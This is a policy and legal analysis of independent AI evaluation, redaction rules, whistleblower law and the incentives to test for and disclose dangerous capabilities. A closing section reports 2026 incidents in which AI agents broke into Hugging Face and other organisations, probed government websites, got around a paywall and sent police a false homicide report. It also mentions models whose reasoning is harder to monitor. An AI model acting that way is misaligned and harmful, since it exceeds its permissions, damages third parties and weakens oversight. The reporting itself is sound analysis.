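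Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She values those conversations because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI often approves the individual members of an evaluator's team. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise".

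OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements about what they have learned informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying evaluators will see some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but concluded that the arrangement does not fulfil Altman's promise.

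The critics are right that restricted access limits a report more than redaction does. An evaluator can mark where the company removed a passage, but it often doesn't know what the company never showed it. OpenAI's fear of leaks is also reasonable, since an evaluator can remember a training technique long after leaving, but OpenAI has other ways to reduce that risk. During the monitoring project, the evaluators used OpenAI devices that never left its offices, and someone accompanied them on site. A company that controls copying this closely has less reason to restrict what evaluators may read.

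The White House Accord that AI companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. OpenAI says the four agreements support its commitments under the accord. Neither the accord nor any other document gives the evaluators a right to more than the agreements provide.

### Who decides on redactions under the law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended that the state "trust but verify" AI companies' claims, using independent evaluators as well as the companies' own disclosures. Later that year California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a report with each new advanced model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including help with biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, and describe to what extent outside evaluators took part.

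The developer decides what to redact from these documents. It may remove information when this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Only California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The five-year rule helps because the attorney general can later compare the two versions. But an evaluator who believes a company has hidden an alarming test result as a "trade secret" can only complain to the state and hope it investigates. Senate Bill 53 also does not override the evaluator's contract or give the evaluator a right to publish its own report.

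Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need. The duty of confidentiality also applies to independent experts the Commission appoints to test a model. Article 78 therefore makes it easier for developers to hand over their secrets, but it doesn't ensure that the public learns anything.

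Under Article 78, a public authority rather than the developer decides what to release from the authority's files. A separate EU law lets anyone living in the EU request documents from the Commission, which may refuse in order to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A person whose request fails can go to court, although this can take years. A developer can also go to court if the Commission decides to release something the developer considers secret. The public can't use this law to get reports that an evaluator wrote only for the developer unless the Commission obtains a copy.

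US companies can also argue that a law forcing them to reveal trade secrets takes their property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. In *Monsanto*, the company challenged a law that let the government publish health and safety data about its pesticides. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property, but held that a company has no claim if it submits data when the law already allows publication. Monsanto could have a claim only for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality.

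In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to give the state each brand's ingredient list, which the state could publish. Together with the pesticide case, this suggests that a disclosure law is more likely to survive a legal challenge if it requires test results and announces the rule in advance than if it requires a recipe. An AI model's score on a virology test is closer to the pesticide data, while its training data and methods are closer to the cigarette ingredients.

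A court has already considered this argument in a case about AI. Another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The developer xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the summary would reveal any. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern safety tests. The argument would be harder to make against Senate Bill 53, because that law lets developers redact trade secrets before publishing.

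## Employees who report dangers, and the law that protects them

An employee can often see what a developer does not show its evaluators, and may read a test result before anyone outside the company knows that the model exists. But she depends on the company for her salary, and often for shares worth several times as much. If she reports a danger and loses her job, the law usually protects her only if the company's conduct was also illegal.

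### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law that covers every employee. Congress has passed separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, for example, it passed one to protect employees who report fraud against shareholders.

An engineer who reports that her company lied to investors about a model's safety may have some protection. But she may have none if the company told no lies and only trained a model that can help someone grow a dangerous virus, because training such a model is generally legal.

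Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A government scientist who tests a model therefore has more protection than an engineer at the company that built it. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, although New York's covers more.

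### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Such an agreement goes further than a non-disclosure agreement because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public information.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in how OpenAI would handle very advanced AI, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues valued his shares at nearly $2 million. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI stopped using them and released former employees from them.

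In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let employees report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who go public after every other channel has failed.

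OpenAI could fix the exit agreements by cancelling them. A dismissal is harder to judge because the company can usually point to a rule the employee broke.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to preserve "monitorability", the ability to read a model's written reasoning and notice when it misbehaves. Jasmine Wang had argued for slowing down development of the most advanced AI. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees.

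OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it generally keeps employment matters private. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

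The researchers dispute this, but each describes a different case:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and he says that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
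- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, and told the executive immediately.

Financial Express reports that the three also denied leaking information to The Information, a news outlet, about OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

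The Wall Street Journal, quoted on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, had already reported that OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, citing people familiar with the matter. The report matches what Korbak and Balesni say they heard, but it doesn't settle whether they had permission or explain Wang's case. METR declined to comment to NPR, whose report KJZZ carried.

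OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or which rules they broke. It is also unclear whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs, which would be some of the best evidence of the company's motive. None of the three appears to have sued, and no court or outside investigator appears to have examined the dismissals. Mowshowitz is sceptical of OpenAI because of its record but accepts that it could have good reasons that it cannot easily publish.

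The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed its limited agreement with METR in November, but the agreement doesn't show why it dismissed the researchers.

Employees have made similar allegations before, and most are equally hard to check. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he was really fired for warning the board about security.

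A lawsuit against xAI may produce better evidence, because a court can order both sides to hand over documents. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer at the company, filed the case in a California state court. He alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders.

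### An engineer with a biological finding

An employee's legal protection depends on her job, what she reports and whom she tells. Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI developer maintains the software that runs its capability evaluations. She notices that an unreleased model, tested without its safeguards, helped people with no laboratory training through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus. Nobody has told the government, and her manager tells her to drop the subject.

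An employee who wants to report a danger could go to a regulator, an outside evaluator such as METR, or a journalist. Three laws in force and one bill before Congress affect that choice.

### The federal immunity for trade secrets

The result and the design of the test may be trade secrets, so the company could sue the engineer for revealing them. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016, gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if two conditions hold:

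- She discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or to a lawyer.
- Her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

She may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers have to mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret case.

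The engineer may not meet the second condition, because her company has not released the model and so may not have broken any law yet. If it later releases the model and leaves the test out of the risk summary that California requires, she can suspect a violation and use the immunity. The immunity therefore becomes more useful as legislators give companies more duties.

She also has to show that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim at the start of the case because it did not yet have the facts that would prove his immunity. So even an employee who is entitled to immunity may have to pay to defend a lawsuit.

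The immunity doesn't stop the company from dismissing her. Nor does it excuse breaking into files that she had no right to open.

### California's Senate Bill 53

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague on the risk staff who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

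An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the bill's own rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. The second condition covers some dangers that are legal, which most state laws do not cover.

Sayidali and colleagues object that the threshold is too high. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The engineer can probably meet this threshold, since an outbreak could easily harm more than 50 people. An employee who has found a cyber capability may have more trouble, because the definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that coaches a human attacker may fall outside it.

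Whether the law protects the engineer may depend more on her job than on the size of the danger. It covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and critics object that lawmakers narrowed the group before passing the bill. The engineer maintains test software, so the company could argue that other people assess the risk. If she suspects that the company broke a law, an older Californian statute protects her whatever her job is. If the danger breaks no law, she would first have to show that her job is one the newer law covers.

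The rules on proof favour her more. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

In a case like Korbak's, the warnings to managers might be protected if they concerned a catastrophic risk, but the conversations with METR would not be, because METR is not on the law's list of recipients. A company that dismissed an employee for the warnings could therefore defend itself by citing the conversations, but it would have to convince the court that it would have dismissed the employee for the conversations alone.

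### The EU whistleblower directive

Now suppose the engineer works in one of the company's EU offices. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

The directive covers far more people than Senate Bill 53. It includes contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and former employees, whether or not their work concerns risk. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The engineer may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and she can send a report about a general-purpose model to the European Commission's AI Office.

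To be protected, she still has to be reporting a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that sells a model in the EU and ignores her finding may well be breaking it. If the company has assessed the danger properly and chosen a reasonable response, she has no breach to report, however worried she is. The directive also counts acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as breaches, which somewhat widens what she can report. National laws can go further, as in France, which protects people who report a threat to the public interest.

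Of the four laws here, only the directive can protect someone who goes to the press. It does so in limited circumstances:

- She has reported to an authority, and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that a report to the authority would lead to retaliation or has little chance of success.

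A working biological capability in a model that goes on sale next week could meet the condition about danger. In a dispute, a court would decide whether it did only after the disclosure, so an employee who relies on the condition takes a considerable risk.

If the company dismisses an employee, she has to show that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes the company retaliated, and the company has to prove it had proper grounds for dismissing her. A protected report also shields her from trade-secret claims if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

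### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would fill much of the gap in American law. Its sponsors also had OpenAI's agreements in mind. Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage people from talking to the government.

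The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, when they report either of two kinds of problem. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", which in the bill means only a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, though the term is broader elsewhere. The second is an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

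The engineer would rely on the part about danger. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the engineer would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. But she would have to describe a failure to respond to the danger, because the capability alone is not a violation. If the company has only just found the capability and has begun work on safeguards, a report may come too early. Her manager's instruction to drop the subject strengthens her case considerably.

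An employee could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. She could also tell her manager, or someone else working for the company who she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct. The list does not include independent evaluators. An embedded evaluator might qualify as someone "working for" the company, but a court would have to decide that.

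The bill would do little to protect evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for her work. If an unpaid evaluator such as METR made an unwelcome report, the developer could withdraw the evaluator's access without violating the bill.

To prove retaliation, the engineer would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company could then defend itself only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The bill takes this test from a law that protects airline employees. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case about financial fraud, the Supreme Court considered the same test and held that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. That holding would help someone in Korbak's position, who has only a spoken explanation and no access to the company's files.

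If she won, she would get her job back with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages, including her legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 in back pay before interest. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes shares, which were the main thing Kokotajlo stood to lose. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

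Under the bill, she could sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after she learned the relevant facts. But she would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor and wait up to 180 days for a decision. The airline law, whose procedure the bill borrows, normally gives employees only 90 days to make that complaint.

The bill also may not protect employees whose reports reveal trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act", and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If the engineer gives a regulator secret evidence of a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that her report was unlawful and so isn't protected. The ban on waiving rights by contract would help her against a non-disclosure agreement, but it's unclear whether it would protect her from a claim under trade-secret law. Congress could fix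 this by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

| | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Yes, in confidence and if she suspects illegality | No | No |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes, if her job includes handling such risks | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if she reports a breach of the AI Act | Not in general | Only after an authority fails to act, or in special circumstances such as imminent danger |
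| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond properly | Only if the evaluator counts as working for the company | No |

Employees have the weakest legal protection when they report to outside evaluators, although an evaluator may be the recipient best able to judge the finding. A regulator may have no virologist available, and few journalists could tell a serious result from information already in textbooks.

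### The attempt to pass the bill

In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block by objecting. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as still pending on 5 November but doesn't mention who objected. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them.

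Its protections could still become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical version as an amendment to that bill. Lawmakers were still arguing over additions to it in November, mainly about chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again in a Senate with a Democratic majority.

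The bill has broad support among campaigners. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, mentions a letter from 22 groups. Some of the bill's supporters worry that Congress will pass it as part of a package that cancels state AI laws. In a coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) called for the federal protections in addition to state laws, and argued that the bill can only fulfil its potential if there are meaningful AI laws. Without such laws, the bill would still protect reports of danger, but a regulator who receives the engineer's report may have no power to act on it.

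### Leaks to rivals

Companies fear leaks from their own employees as well as from embedded evaluators. A researcher who explains to outsiders why a model's reasoning is hard to monitor may have to reveal how the company built the model. OpenAI can reasonably want to know what its employees share, even with an organisation it has invited in.

The laws deal with this mainly by limiting who may receive a report. None of them protects someone who tells a competitor. The trade-secret immunity covers only reports made in confidence, and the EU directive in most cases protects people who go to the press only if they do so as a last resort. An engineer can also report test results without explaining how the company trained the model.

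The Senate bill is less strict about reports to members of Congress. Members have no general duty to keep such a report secret, and the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so they could reveal a trade secret or a hazardous method. None of the four laws requires the engineer to leave out the exact inputs that made the model helpful, or the recipient to store them safely.

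Other lawmakers want companies to watch their employees more closely. In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of models. The suppliers would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Such measures are sensible against spies, but a monitoring system may also flag an engineer who copies test results for a regulator. A company therefore needs to check why she copied them before it acts.

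### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their employees

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation against employees who report concerns in good faith, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that employees may go to government agencies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised employees a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

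OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of complaints, while Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement deals more directly with public criticism. Neither gives an employee a general right to hand confidential test results to an evaluator or a journalist. Since January, Senate Bill 53 has also required both companies to run an anonymous reporting channel for the risk staff the law covers, and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

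An anonymous channel would not have helped Korbak much, because his work required him to speak to METR under his own name. He needed to know in advance what he could share and who could approve it. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, but its public statement of 9 October contained no such rules.

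## What a company risks by testing for a danger and reporting it

A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities creates records that whistleblowers can disclose and that courts, regulators and shareholders who sue can demand. If the records show that the company knew about a danger, a lawsuit or investigation can cost it much more. A company that never ran the test has no such records, so the law can give companies a reason not to test.

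### How a test result becomes evidence

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer will argue that it could not have predicted the crime. That argument is much weaker if the developer's own capability evaluation found, before release, that the model could break into hospital networks. The hospital could also use the result to seek punitive damages, which courts sometimes award when a company knowingly ignored a danger.

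The hospital might also sue for product liability, claiming that the model was defectively designed or lacked a proper warning. Manufacturers are strictly liable for some defects, which means they are liable however careful they were. But in design and warning claims, most American courts still ask which risks the company could have foreseen, so test results matter here too.

These rules cover products, but an AI model may count as a service, so it is unclear whether they apply. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls this an open question in its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The company warned investors that it could face claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn.

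A developer that doesn't know about a danger can still be liable, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have known. If it skips a test its competitors run, it may be negligent for skipping it. But the plaintiff then has to prove what the test would have found, which is harder than showing the jury a result the company already had.

The best-known AI cases so far concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide say that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They use records from this system, which OpenAI built to detect danger, to argue that the company knew he was at risk. OpenAI denies responsibility. Similarly, a victim of a cyberattack could use the results of a capability evaluation to argue that the developer knew its model could help attackers.

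### Why legal privilege protects little

Companies can keep some documents out of court through legal privilege. In the United States, this privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

Neither rule protects the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that what employees tell a company's lawyers can be privileged, but the other side may still ask the employees what happened. Even if an engineer's email telling a lawyer a model's virology score is privileged, the other side can still ask the engineer for the score.

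Hiring investigators through a lawyer does not always keep their report from people suing the company. After a data breach in 2019, lawyers for the bank Capital One had the security firm Mandiant investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit.

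Capability evaluations look even more like ordinary business documents, since developers run them before major releases and publish summaries. A company can ask its testers to write less down or to send everything through a lawyer, but then the engineers who have to fix the problem also learn less, and an outside evaluator has less to check.

### Misleading customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can sue a company for deceiving its customers without having to prove intent. A developer is an obvious target if it advertises strong safeguards while its own tests show that users can easily get around them. Not knowing about such a weakness protects a company less here than in a negligence suit, because the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it.

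Investors can sue over misleading statements too. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, a company is usually not liable just for staying silent, but it can be liable for a half-truth. Investors also have to show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and an internal test result is good evidence of that. Under the stricter rules for public offerings, a company can be liable for an important misstatement in the offering documents even if it was an honest mistake.

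The record of a company's decision to stay silent can hurt it more than the record of the problem itself, as a case against Google shows. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google told nobody. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly filings that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug and the memo that October, and shareholders sued.

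Alphabet discovered a flaw, fixed it and hid it. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed the main claims against the company to proceed, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle, mainly for hiding the flaw.

### When required disclosure reduces testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse a possible drawback of laws that make companies disclose the dangers they find. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. If the law requires disclosure, the firm has to publish whatever it learns; otherwise, it publishes only good news.

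Buyers are suspicious of a silent firm, but they can't tell whether it has found something bad or never tested. A firm with bad news can therefore hide among the firms that did not test. This makes testing more attractive, because the firm gains from a good result and loses little from a bad one.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a product causes each buyer an expected harm of 0 or 4, with equal probability, and the firm earns (10 − h)²/4 when buyers expect a harm of h.

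- If the law requires disclosure, buyers assume that a firm without results has an average product. They expect a harm of 2, and the firm earns 16. If it tests, it earns 25 after a good result and 9 after a bad one, which averages 17. The test is worth 1 to the firm.
- If disclosure is voluntary and half of all firms test, buyers expect a harm of about 2.7 from a silent firm, because some silent firms are hiding bad results. A silent firm earns about 13.4. A firm that tests earns 25 after a good result and 13.4 after a bad one, which averages 19.2. The test is worth 5.8.

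A firm that would have to pay 3 for the test runs it only if it is allowed to hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either required or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Required disclosure gives buyers the bad news, while voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and therefore more published good news. Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), used a different model and found that requiring sellers to disclose was desirable.

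The result also depends on who pays for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare three rules:

- With no liability, required disclosure reduces testing, as in the example.
- Under negligence, the result is the same. Firms take enough care to avoid liability, so buyers still bear the harm and still want to know about it. Negligence here means carelessness in making the product, not a failure to warn.
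- Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference. Buyers know the firm will compensate them, so the information does not affect what they buy.

If users can protect themselves, a strictly liable firm has a reason to publish bad news, because it would otherwise have to pay for accidents that users' precautions would have prevented.

The model fits dangerous capabilities badly in two ways. In it, the harm falls on buyers, who can punish a firm by going elsewhere, whereas a cyberattack or an epidemic mostly harms people who never bought the AI system. Strict liability also requires a firm that can pay, but an epidemic could cost far more than any developer is worth.

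Polinsky and Shavell note that the drawback would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. In practice, regulators require only particular tests. US rules, for instance, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A law requiring AI developers to test their models on a fixed list of biological questions would have the same weakness.

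### A developer decides whether to look

Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm decides how carefully to make its product before it learns about the danger, so in their model a bad result does not lead to a fix. For an AI developer, the chance to fix the problem is the main reason to test.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. A test costs 1. If the test finds the capability, the developer adds safeguards that prevent the harm, but it has to disclose the finding, which costs it 30 in lawsuits, investigations and lost sales. If the model has the capability and the developer hasn't tested for it, the developer eventually pays 10 on average, because many victims won't be able to prove their case.

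| Situation | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | No |
| Disclosure costs only 3 | 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 | 2 | Yes |
| An unfound danger costs 40 | 7 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Yes |
| The developer may fix the danger and tell nobody | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| The danger is ten times less likely, and disclosure costs nothing | 1 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | No |

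In general, the developer tests only if an undiscovered danger would cost it more than disclosure would, by at least the cost of the test divided by the chance of finding something. Here the test costs 1 and the chance is 0.2, so the difference must be at least 5.

A government can encourage developers to test by reducing the legal risk of disclosure, for example with a liability shield, or by punishing those that skip standard tests. Letting developers keep their findings secret also leads them to test, but then other companies whose models have the same capability never hear of it.

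The last case in the table, a danger that is unlikely but would be terrible, is the most worrying for biological weapons. The developer does not test even if disclosure is free, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Lowering the cost of disclosure therefore cannot solve the problem, and the developer would need a legal duty to test or a motive that the calculation leaves out.

This example leaves out several considerations. A developer's staff may want to prevent a catastrophe. A reputation for honesty can attract customers and employees. Developers also can't easily avoid learning about cyber capabilities, because they measure a model's programming ability in order to sell it. A company rarely knows the chance of danger precisely enough to put it at 0.2, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on the best way to model such risks.

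A warning about a capability can double as advertising, so a company may lose little by disclosing one, or even gain. But safeguards annoy the buyers such a warning attracts. In September 2026 Anthropic advertised new models that set off their safeguards less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

An incident has no such marketing value. If money explains what companies disclose, they should announce capabilities readily and incidents reluctantly.

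### How quickly companies disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered or misused other people's systems several times, mostly during tests. The table lists incidents whose disclosure dates are at least roughly known.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | Did it come forward unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | Only partly, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in |
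| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Apparently, but nine days after OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | Unclear, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny |
| Claude sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide | July | October | Unclear, because the FTC investigation was already public |
| Claude got around a paywall to collect voter counts for the state of Georgia | Before 25 October | 25 October | Unclear, for the same reason |

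Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so the next day. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this so quickly, but Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack anyway.

Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence that a company will voluntarily report an embarrassing incident, because none of the three organisations appears to have gone public first. But OpenAI's announcement had already made such a disclosure less risky, since Anthropic would not be the first company to admit that its models had broken into someone's systems. The announcement had also given other developers a reason to check their own tests.

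The false homicide report took about three months to become public. A long gap may only mean that a company found out late, but in some cases both companies were slow to tell the government, according to Ars Technica, as cited in Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). A federal task force has since ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

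These cases fit the prediction that companies disclose incidents more reluctantly than capabilities. But the list contains only incidents that became public, so it leaves out any that companies have successfully hidden.

### The FTC and Senate investigations

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that included OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded that Anthropic executives testify. By early November it had taken no legal action against either company.

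The demands cover the companies' internal records and public statements. The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC is looking at misleading claims about safety or capabilities. A company could therefore get into trouble for exaggerating a danger as well as for playing it down.

News reports don't establish that the companies' disclosures prompted the FTC to investigate them. Infobae, citing Reuters, traces the investigation to incidents reported since July. But Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says only that it began in the summer. Whether or not the disclosures prompted the investigation, they probably shaped what the FTC asked for. People at other AI companies have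 also received demands for testimony, so a company that disclosed less has not necessarily avoided scrutiny.

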